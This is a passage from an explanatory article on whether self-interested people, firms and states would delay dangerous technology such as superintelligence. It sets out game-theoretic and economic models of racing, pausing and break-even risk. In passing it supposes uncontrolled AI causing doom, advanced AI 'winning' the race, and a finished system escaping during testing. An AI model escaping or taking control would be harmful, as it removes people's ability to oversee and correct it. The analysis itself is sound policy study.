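# Whether self-interest alone favours delaying dangerous technology

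## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Whether self-interest alone favours delaying dangerous technology is a question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The question is whether people, firms and states that care only about their own gains and losses would slow the development of a technology that promises great rewards but could cause a shared catastrophe, or race to build it. A shared catastrophe harms the developer, its rivals and everyone else, as the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory could. Most of the recent literature concerns advanced artificial intelligence (AI), above all superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and that its makers might fail to control.

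One intuition is that even selfish actors will slow down once they see the danger, because nobody wants to die. Sloan's blog post *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of the AI company OpenAI, who expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace but also wants governments to coordinate. The opposite intuition is that whoever slows down loses, so only law or altruism can slow a race. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argued in 2025 that a moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, sets out to rebut this claim. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they regard certain defeat as worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall,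 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a comparison of this reasoning with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who agree about how dangerous the technology is can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because some may think coming second is worse than the gamble.

### What self-interest covers, and for whom

"Self-interest alone" includes survival, wealth, profit and power, along with any deal that each side still wants to keep after making it. It excludes concern for strangers and for people not yet born, as well as legal compulsion, where an authority stops an actor that would rather continue.

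That condition on deals is stricter than it may look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells a case from David Hume, in which one farmer's corn is ripe today and a neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Each would gain from the other's help. But once the first farmer's corn is in, he has no selfish reason to help the next day. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help today, so both work alone and lose their harvests. A promise would not have changed this, because a deal among selfish actors lasts only where breaking it leaves an actor worse off than keeping it, perhaps because the other side would retaliate or because breaking it could bring on the catastrophe.

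Self-interest means different things for different actors. A person has a life and some wealth to protect. A firm has profits, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a disaster as an event that permanently ends both competing firms' profits and does them no other harm. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take a state's self-interest to mean mainly survival, prosperity and position among other states. They concede that treating a state as a single rational actor is a simplification, because a governing party that faces an election every four years may act against the country's longer-term interest.

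Delay also comes in three kinds. One actor may slow down alone while its rivals carry on. All of them may slow down without a contract, each because it expects the others to. Or all may slow down under an enforced agreement, with inspections and penalties. Enforced delay still counts as self-interested if every party consents to the enforcement, as when all parties to a treaty are willing to pay for its inspections. A statute that stops an unwilling firm is the kind of compulsion that "self-interest alone" rules out. A firm that lobbies for a law to bind itself and its competitors is a borderline case, because its motive is selfish but the delay depends on state power.

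Combining three kinds of actor with three kinds of delay gives nine separate questions, which may have different answers. A chief executive may privately want a pause even though pausing alone would ruin the firm. The same firm may gladly sign an agreement that holds its competitors to the same pace.

### The terms

Racing means developing as fast as one can and taking fewer precautions as a result. Restraint means developing more slowly than one could. It includes pausing, which is stopping for a time, and pacing, which is advancing no faster than safety work does.

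A payoff is how much an actor values an outcome. Two people who each win a ticket to the same concert have different payoffs if only one of them likes the band. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that only these valuations matter in the theory. A game between two states can therefore change completely if one of them comes to fear a disaster more, even if their machines and budgets stay the same.

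A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an actor whatever the others do. Fastening a seat belt, for example, is best for a driver however well or badly everyone else drives. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would each rather go together than go to their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and game theory alone does not determine which one they will end up in.

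In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant for each actor, meaning that each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does with hers, and the same is true for Rose. So they both keep their caps, although both would be better off if they swapped.

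In a trust game, each actor prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. Two people moving a heavy sofa are in this position, since each will lift if the other does but neither wants to lift alone. The game is also called a stag hunt, trust dilemma or coordination game. (Experimental economists also use "trust game" for a different game, in which one person hands money to another and hopes to get some back.) A trust game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both actors prefer mutual restraint. The obstacle to reaching it is each actor's doubt about the other, which reassurance can reduce. Reassurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where an actor certain of its rival's restraint would still race.

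People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the trust game when they talk about AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation where everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a trust game just as well. The two games differ in what a laboratory would do if it knew that all the others had stopped.

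The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an actor marks down future payoffs. A person who values 100 dollars now the same as 105 dollars in a year has a discount rate of 5 percent. At that rate, a payoff thirty years away counts for a little under a quarter of its face value. At 20 percent, it counts for less than half a percent, so a catastrophe that far off has little effect on the actor's decision.

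The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Engineers use the same measure for machinery. LibreTexts' *Failure Rates and Survival Probabilities* gives the example of a building manager who needs to know how likely an elevator that still works today is to fail in the next period. Under the standard formula, given in IEEE's *Hazard Function*, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over a period is the exponential of minus the hazard summed over that period, so a steady hazard of 2 percent a year leaves about a 55 percent chance of avoiding it for thirty years. A hazard that ends all later payoffs also acts like extra discounting, since a reward next year is worth less to someone who may not be there to collect it.

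### How the question entered the AI debate

In 2013 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the second intuition mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*, where each team has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, challenged the picture of an arms race in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace observed that people who feared extinction from AI had put enormous effort into designing safe systems but had hardly considered slowing the dangerous ones. A common reason was that caution would hold back the most careful developers and leave development to the reckless ones. Grace replied by asking which game the developers were actually playing, and compared three simple ones. In each, two players choose whether to build, and each has ten units of property at stake.

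In the first game, the arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other owns. A player who builds alone gains nine units, and the other loses ten. If both build, each wastes one unit. Building is therefore dominant, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Grace then changes one assumption, so that everything is destroyed if either player builds. Both players lose their ten units, and a builder also loses the cost of building. A player whose rival builds will lose the ten units either way, and would only lose more by building too. Not building is therefore the dominant strategy in this "suicide race", meaning that it is the better choice whether or not the rival builds.

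The third game puts the chance of destruction at one half, which turns the arms race into a trust game. A player who builds alone has an even chance of gaining nine units or losing eleven, an average loss of one, so restraint is better if the rival is restrained. If the rival builds, a player who holds back loses ten units for certain, while one who also builds loses six on average, so building is better.

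With Grace's other numbers held fixed, building is the dominant choice as long as the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. Between 45 and 90 percent the players are in a trust game, and above 90 percent neither should build, whatever the other does. Grace says that the payoffs are made up, and that human extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. But a larger loss lowers only the first boundary. If the loss from destruction is a hundred units instead of ten, building against a rival who holds back stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 percent, while building against a rival who builds is still worthwhile up to 90 percent. This is because the game assumes that once one player has built, a second builder adds no further danger. A player who cannot prevent the catastrophe by abstaining may as well compete for the gains available if it doesn't happen,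 however terrible it would be. If a second builder did add danger, a larger loss would lower the upper boundary too.

Grace also disputes the idea that restraint by many parties needs a world government. Almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because almost nobody would gain by it. If building a certain kind of AI were bad for whoever built it, good information might be enough to stop most people, except those who were mistaken or had unusual values. This is the purest form of the first intuition. It applies only where the danger is high enough to make building a bad bet even without a competitor. For less extreme cases, Grace points to stigma and custom, which also work on selfish people because they too dislike being shamed.

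Friends raised a harder objection with Grace. If there is a small chance of survival, and rivals with worse values will build AI anyway, then who wins matters so much in the cases where people survive that racing may be worth it. Grace answered with a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, uncontrolled AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If the other player puts all its effort into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. Going as slowly as possible is still that player's best choice, because a safer win for the rival is worth more to it than a chance of winning unsafely itself.

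That result depends on what the player values. Grace's players value whole futures, so a good future is worth a great deal to them even when someone else brings it about. A person who would live in that future might also value it highly for selfish reasons. A firm that values only profits gains much less when a competitor succeeds safely, so the example is weak evidence that firms would hold back. Grace concluded only that whether to speed up or slow down is not obvious, and that the answer changes as many parameters vary within their plausible ranges.

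Another objection is that delay is futile, because if the careful developers stop, somebody else will build the system a year or two later. Grace thinks even that much delay could be worthwhile, since safety research would continue and politics and public opinion can change quickly. Grace also describes a selfish motive against delay. If advanced AI would let people live very long lives, a delay that hardly matters to posterity could deprive people alive now of that chance.

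In a May 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI development to a crowd crossing thin ice towards riches on the far shore, rather than to an arms race. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but a person may be tempted to sprint, thinking that someone else might sprint too, and less carefully. A country can win an ordinary arms race, but in the AI race, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) added a distinction between what people are doing and what is in their interest. Even if cities are hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, that does not show that a city gains by hauling in another. Also in 2026, several heads of AI companies called for slower development, and Fudenberg and Koh asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

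### What the answer depends on

Whether delay serves an actor's self-interest depends first on how large the risk is and how fast waiting reduces it. A pause is worth little if safety work makes no progress during it, and if the risk is very high and waiting would not lower it, the actor has a reason to abandon the technology rather than delay it. The actor's horizon also matters, meaning its discount rate and how long it expects to be around to enjoy the rewards or suffer the harm. So does the share of the harm that it bears, because a firm can lose no more than everything it has, even if its product does a thousand times that much damage to other people.

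The remaining quantities involve rivals. The winner's advantage is how much better it is to develop the technology first than second, and it may be anything from a few months' extra sales to lasting military supremacy. A large advantage encourages preemption, which means acting early so that a rival does not act first. The incentive may differ between the frontrunner, who can perhaps be somewhat cautious without losing the lead, and the laggard, who may see cutting corners as the only way to catch up. Each actor's decision also depends heavily on what its rivals do and on what it believes about them and about the danger. A government that considers the technology safe will race however much it values its own survival, and a rival that knows this may conclude that holding back would not prevent the danger.

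## How much risk and delay one person would choose without rivals

Suppose that one person controls a dangerous technology, has no competitors and cares only about their own life. A successful launch would make that life longer or better, and a failed one would kill everybody. If the only options are to launch now or never, and p is the chance of failure, launching pays if

(1 − p) × value of life with the technology > value of life without it.

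The break-even risk, or the highest risk worth taking, is 1 minus the ratio of the value of life without the technology to its value with it. For example, if success would double the value of the person's life, they should accept any risk below 50 percent.

### Launching now or never

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this test to the average person alive today, who has about 40 years left, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, lowering everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, about 0.07 percent a year, people would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. A 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 56 years, more than the 40 the person would otherwise expect. Bostrom compares the choice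 to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because a person who never launches superintelligence will still die of something else.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology added only 20 years to the original 40, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

Discounting also greatly lowers the break-even risk. Someone with a steady yearly death rate m and a discount rate ρ values the rest of their life at 1/(m + ρ) years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 only about 33, since most of the extra centuries are too distant to count for much. Bostrom's formulas then give a break-even risk of about 44 percent. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, the figure rises to 72 percent.

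People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Including diminishing returns, at a strength taken from health economics studies, lowers the break-even risk from 72 percent to about 61 percent. This correction is mild, since a person with these preferences would still accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, leaving discounting aside. Anyone who finds that reckless should have a lower break-even risk than Bostrom's.

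### When the reward is money rather than time

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), reached much lower figures for a technology that makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives. In its model, running an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

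A year of life in the United States is worth about 250,000 dollars by common estimates, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should start running the AI. But as they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

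How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If gamma is 2, it is worth a quarter as much, and if gamma is 3, an eighth.

With a gamma of 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of 33 percent. With a gamma of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. With a gamma of 3, they should stop after about two and a half years, having taken a 2 percent risk. But if the extinction risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the danger would be as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, so they should never start, whatever their gamma.

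Jones poses the problem for a whole society, but a selfish individual would make the same choice. Everyone in this model shares equally in the gain and the danger, so the number of people cancels out.

In a second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at once and, if it survives, consumption grows by 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent. Jones also considers infinite consumption, and an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The break-even risks are as follows.

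| How fast the value of extra consumption falls | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (gamma just above 1) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (gamma of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (gamma of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3, consumption can make a year of life only so good, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to that limit. Even unlimited wealth then justifies little risk. The limit doesn't apply to longer life, which adds years rather than luxury to each year. Jones writes that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units".

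Life extension explains most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom. With Bostrom's death rates, a 3 percent discount rate and a gamma of 2, Jones's second formula gives a break-even risk of about 6 percent when AI only makes people richer, and about 48 percent when it also lets them live for 1,400 years. The risk a selfish person would accept thus depends far more on whether the technology would greatly extend their life than on how rich it would make them.

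### When waiting is worthwhile

A person who can launch later can also wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. A coding error affected the original results on pauses, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

A simple rule shows when waiting pays. Suppose that ordinary life during the wait has no value, so that the person cares only about reaching a successful launch. Launching after t years is then worth

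exp(−(m + ρ)t) × (1 − p(t)) × value of life with the technology.

The first factor is the chance of still being alive at time t, marked down for impatience, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. The product keeps rising, and the person should keep waiting, as long as

yearly fall in p > (m + ρ) × (1 − p).

The left side is the benefit of another year of safety work. The right side is the loss from waiting that year, since the person may die before the launch and must wait longer for the reward. That loss applies only to the share of launches that would have succeeded without the extra year. With a rival, the right side would also include the chance that someone else launches first.

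A technology might carry a 20 percent risk today, which safety work reduces according to p(t) = 0.2 exp(−0.3t). At first the risk falls by 6 percentage points a year. A person whose annual death rate and discount rate add up to 1 percent loses 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.8 points, by waiting the first year, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, and after about 6.1 years it no longer exceeds the loss, so the person launches at a risk of 3.2 percent. Their chance of success, discounted for the delay, has risen from 80 percent to 91 percent.

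With a combined rate of 5 percent, the person waits only about 1.1 years and launches at a risk of 14 percent. Waiting raises their marked-down chance of success by only about one percentage point. At 8 percent, waiting the first year would lower that chance by 6.4 points through discounting and raise it by 6 through lower risk, so they launch immediately. Firms and government offices may have shorter horizons, and so higher rates, than the people who work in them.

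Following the simple rule leads people to launch too early, because it ignores the value of ordinary life. In Bostrom's fuller formula, the risk at which a person should launch equals the risk under the simple rule multiplied by the now-or-never break-even risk. If the break-even risk is 97 percent, the correction is small. But for Bostrom's average person with a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risk is 44 percent if life after the launch would be longer but no better. In the example above, that person should launch at a risk of 7 percent instead of 15, which means waiting about 3.6 years instead of ten months.

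The correction also explains why a high discount rate can either lengthen or shorten the wait a person would choose. It makes them impatient for the reward, but it also reduces the value of distant extra centuries, which gives them more reason to protect the life they already have. Bostrom finds that discounting lengthens the wait if the technology would only extend life, and can shorten it if life would also become much better.

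Bostrom calculates these waiting times for a technology that starts with a 50 percent risk. Each column after the second adds an assumption to the previous column.

| Yearly cut in the risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good | Diminishing returns to extra life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
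| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because the risk soon falls low enough to launch. They are also short when it is very slow, because the person may die before it achieves much. The longest waits come at speeds in between. A long wait can still end in a risky launch. Under the assumptions in the last column, a person launches at a risk of about 21 percent if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and at about 4 percent if it cuts the risk by half each year.

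### Why the old and the ill would choose sooner dates

People who differ only in age or health should choose different launch dates, because they face different risks of dying while they wait. In the 20 percent example, and without discounting, someone with a 1 percent yearly chance of dying waits six years, while a seriously ill person with an 8 percent chance launches at once. The ill person may not live to benefit from a safer launch and has less to lose if a launch fails. If the choice is now or never, and the discount rate is 3 percent, a young adult with 60 expected years left breaks even at a risk of about 34 percent, compared with about 80 percent for someone with eight years left.

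People who are poor or miserable also have reason to accept more risk, since they lose less if the gamble goes wrong. Jones likewise finds that poor people should accept more risk than rich ones, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

The case for an early launch would be weaker if, as some people think, a life is complete at about seventy and later years add little. The old would then gain little from a launch, and the young would want longer delays because they could lose decades that matter. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little today because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which the technology is supposed to cure. Even now, the old may want those years more than others suppose. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent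 health.

### Moving fast to the capability and then pausing

The waiting times above are based on safety work proceeding at a steady rate. Bostrom argues that it would speed up once the advanced system existed, because researchers could test the system directly and use it in their work. In one set of assumptions, the risk falls by 5 percent a year before the system exists. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

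If such a system existed today, the best pause before full deployment would last three and a half months at a risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years at 80 percent or more. The 1.3-year pause is exactly as long as the two fastest stages. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system were still five years away and the risk were 50 percent, a person able to skip those five years should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

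The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than derives from evidence. Bostrom also assumes that the new system poses a danger only at launch. If the finished system could escape or fall into the wrong hands during testing, building it early would be less attractive. Bostrom does consider the possibility that the world is more dangerous during the pause, with everyone's death rate doubled. At a 20 percent risk, this shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to between six and seven months.

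The person can also learn from testing how dangerous the system is, so the best launch date depends on the results. Bostrom models a person who at first considers seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Riskier systems fail tests more often, so repeated passes justify an early launch and repeated failures justify a longer pause. If the system exists today, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause.

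Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may convince people that pausing is pointless, and they may then refuse a later one that would help. Regulators may demand paperwork that slows useful applications without making anything safer. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, ending it could bring a sudden leap to far more powerful systems. The body that enforces the pause could also become oppressive. Other dangers involve rivals, such as development moving to less scrupulous groups.

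A temporary pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go in but recoils from the cold water every time. Even if people stick to their plans, the pause could continue if those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, because each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades. Bostrom concludes that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

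### Objections to the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people care about more than their own years of life. He thinks they would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Jan Kulveit similarly pointed out, in a comment on the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

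Bostrom answers that concern for family roughly cancels out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. This reply covers only people already alive. Häggström also cares about future generations, whom an early catastrophe would prevent from existing. Bostrom deliberately left that concern for later work.

Even moderate concern for humanity's survival can lower the risk a person would accept. The average person with a 3 percent discount rate had a break-even risk of 44 percent. Assuming humanity would survive if nobody launched, that falls to about 28 percent if the person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and to about 7 percent if they value it ten times as much. It is unclear how much people do value it. Another commenter on the forum argued that falling birth rates and weak climate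 policy suggest most people care much more about the living than about distant descendants. A person who makes sacrifices for people not yet born is no longer acting from self-interest alone, so such concern doesn't change the selfish calculation, but it does make that calculation a poorer guide to what real people would choose.

Another objection is that the models assume, without showing, that the technology would lengthen lives. Suppose a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing the 1,400-year life and otherwise changed nothing. At a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even risk would fall from 44 percent to about 7 percent. Without discounting, it would still be about 77 percent, so doubts about the longer life matter most to people who discount the future.

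Medical progress might also lengthen lives without superintelligence, so people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom considers a breakthrough that lowers everyone's death rate during the pause to the level that corresponds to a 1,400-year life expectancy. If the system exists today and has a 50 percent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to about 15 years at 1.5 percent. Bostrom thinks such a large drop is unlikely to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world.

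Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom's main figures are for someone with 40 years left who is sure to receive the new medicine if the launch succeeds. Bostrom acknowledges that the country or individuals who launch the technology may benefit more than others, but does not model this. A person who might never get the treatment is in the same position as one who doubts that it will exist, and should accept much less risk. A launch also exposes everyone to the danger, including people who would have refused the gamble. Häggström therefore argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Bostrom replied to critics on the forum that one can work out what serves people's interests without settling who should decide. That is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it gives a selfish person who controls the technology no reason to ask anyone else.

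### Why a selfish person may accept more risk than an impartial one

For a purely selfish person, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a random tenth of the population, because that person's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. Jones points out that many people feel the two are very different, which would justify more caution. Derek Parfit tests a similar intuition in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* by imagining that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years but becomes unable to have children as a result, so human history ends with them. A selfish person would have no reason to object, while someone who cares about future generations might think it a terrible loss.

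An impartial person, who counts future people as well as the living, would also wait longer. Humanity may far outlast the people now alive, so the relevant death rate is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from a cause other than the technology. If that chance is 0.1 percent and the impartial person cares only about humanity's long-run survival, they would wait about 13.7 years in the 20 percent example and launch at a risk of 0.3 percent. Under the same rule, a selfish person who has 40 expected years left and does not discount the future would wait about 3.2 years and launch at 7.7 percent. Bostrom made the impartial case for long delays in his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003). *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* treats that essay as the foundation of the view that extinction risks have extraordinary moral weight, and rejects the view.

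Impartial people are not always more cautious, however. When Jones gives the future more weight in the case of infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, the break-even risk falls from 7 to 3 percent if AI only makes people richer. If AI also halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because the many people born later would live longer too. But this is another now-or-never choice. If humanity could wait for a safer launch, an impartial person would have much less reason to accept such a high risk, since future generations could still have longer lives after the delay, though many people alive today could not.

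## Why firms and governments may choose differently from the people in them

A person who launches a dangerous technology that kills everybody loses everything they have. A firm does too, but its loss may be only a small part of the harm it causes. Firms also have investors to satisfy, budgets that can run out and managers who soon move on. All of this can make delay look worse to a firm than to someone who hopes to live another 40 years.

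### The limit on what a firm can lose

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make them liable for $100,000 like one that would make them liable for $30,000, since either would take all they have. They will therefore take too little care, and may take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

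The same reasoning applies to a very large firm if the harm is large enough. Suppose a firm worth 1 trillion dollars can launch a product that has a 90 percent chance of raising its worth to 1.5 trillion and a 10 percent chance of doing 10 trillion dollars of harm, which would bankrupt the firm and leave it worth nothing. Its expected worth if it launches is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.35 trillion, so it launches. If it had to bear the whole harm, the bad outcome would leave it 9 trillion dollars in debt, its expected worth from launching would be 0.45 trillion, and it would wait. For the firm and its victims together, launching brings an expected loss of 0.55 trillion dollars.

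The limit on losses also raises the highest risk that the firm will accept. Launching pays at any risk below 33 percent with the limit, but only below about 5 percent without it. The 33 percent threshold would stay the same if the harm were 1,000 trillion dollars instead of 10 trillion.

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) that studies of environmental damage strongly support this effect and that compulsory insurance can help. Firms may also expect to lose less than everything, because governments cannot credibly promise to let an important industry fail.

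The effect is weaker for moderate disasters. Trout asks whether AI developers could pay 20 billion dollars, roughly the most any company can insure itself for. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but some startups would probably go bankrupt. So for the largest firms, the limit matters mainly when harms reach hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

Governments bear more of the harm than firms do, but a government that cares only about its own country ignores harm to foreigners. If a quarter of the $10 trillion of harm fell on the firm's home country, that country would have an expected gain of about $0.2 trillion from the launch, leaving aside any compensation paid abroad, so its government would have a selfish reason to allow it.

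### How organisations come to have short horizons

Suppose the same firm could cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent by waiting a year. Its expected worth at launch would rise from 1.35 to 1.47 trillion dollars, or about 9 percent. The firm would wait if its investors required a return of 5 percent a year, but would launch at once if they required 20 percent. Investors in young, risky companies often want 20 percent or more, partly to make up for the companies that fail. A firm that bore the whole harm would wait in either case, because waiting would raise its expected worth at launch from 0.45 to 1.29 trillion dollars.

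A firm that is running out of money has even more reason to hurry. If it had a 30 percent chance of going bankrupt during the year, waiting would lower its expected worth to about 1.03 trillion dollars. A struggling firm also has less to lose. If it were worth only 100 billion dollars before the launch, and success would still make it worth 1.5 trillion, launching would raise its expected worth at any risk below 93 percent.

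Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the risk of bankruptcy affects a firm's care differently depending on the most likely cause. A firm that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident may take more care than is worthwhile for society, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor profits takes even less care than its limited assets would explain. Studies have found that firms with low profit margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries, which fits the model, though tight budgets could also explain it.

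Trout quotes John Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024), which observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter. This makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible for preventing very rare accidents. This general lesson from sociological research does not show how much a longer tenure would help. Share prices should partly correct the problem, since investors who foresaw a ruinous disaster in ten years would pay less for the shares today. But investors would have to notice the danger, and they too would ignore any harm that exceeded the firm's value.

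Elections give governments a similar reason to look only a few years ahead. If the risk of catastrophe is a steady 2 percent a year, the chance of one is about 8 percent within a four-year term and 45 percent within thirty years. A government that cared only about the next election would ignore most of this danger, while voters might immediately blame it if delay slowed growth. A party that expects to govern for decades would have a weaker incentive to hurry.

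### Adopting a technology while learning about its dangers

Firms may move too fast even if they plan for the long term and have no competitors. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In the paper's main example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, which would strike after 20 years on average. From then on, every sector still using the technology would suffer damage worth between one and five times its output. Half of the sectors that adopted it would be unable to switch back.

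Waiting is useful because every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The 20 percent chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and to about 3 percent after 40. A sector should switch once

this year's extra output > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × value of all later losses.

Suppose that the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, and that a disaster would do damage worth three times a sector's output. After 20 years, switching would raise that sector's output by 13 percent, but the expected loss would equal 44 percent of output. The gain catches up with the expected loss after about 35 years, so the sector should switch then. The less a sector has to lose, the earlier it should switch, and the whole economy should take about 40 years to switch.

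If the new technology improved by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement favours slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. More of its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay forfeits a smaller share of them. This holds only when the potential damage is large. If the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

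Private firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a firm counts the square root of the full damage, or about 1.7 instead of 3 in the sector above, so it would switch after about 27 years instead of 35. Firms may also switch first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman note that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would have little reason to wait.

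The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. That may be true of misuse that researchers can spot in small trials, but waiting may reveal little about a system that becomes dangerous only at full scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) therefore models learning from use as well as from waiting. Wider use provides information, but it may also make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that people survive the disaster and can return to the old technology in some sectors. The figure of 40 to 60 years is therefore not an estimate of the best delay for a technology that could kill everyone.

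### Whether executives' own lives would make firms careful

One reply is that people make a firm's decisions, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill its executives too. This reply does not apply to lesser disasters, because an executive could survive one that did $10 trillion of harm and might remain rich.

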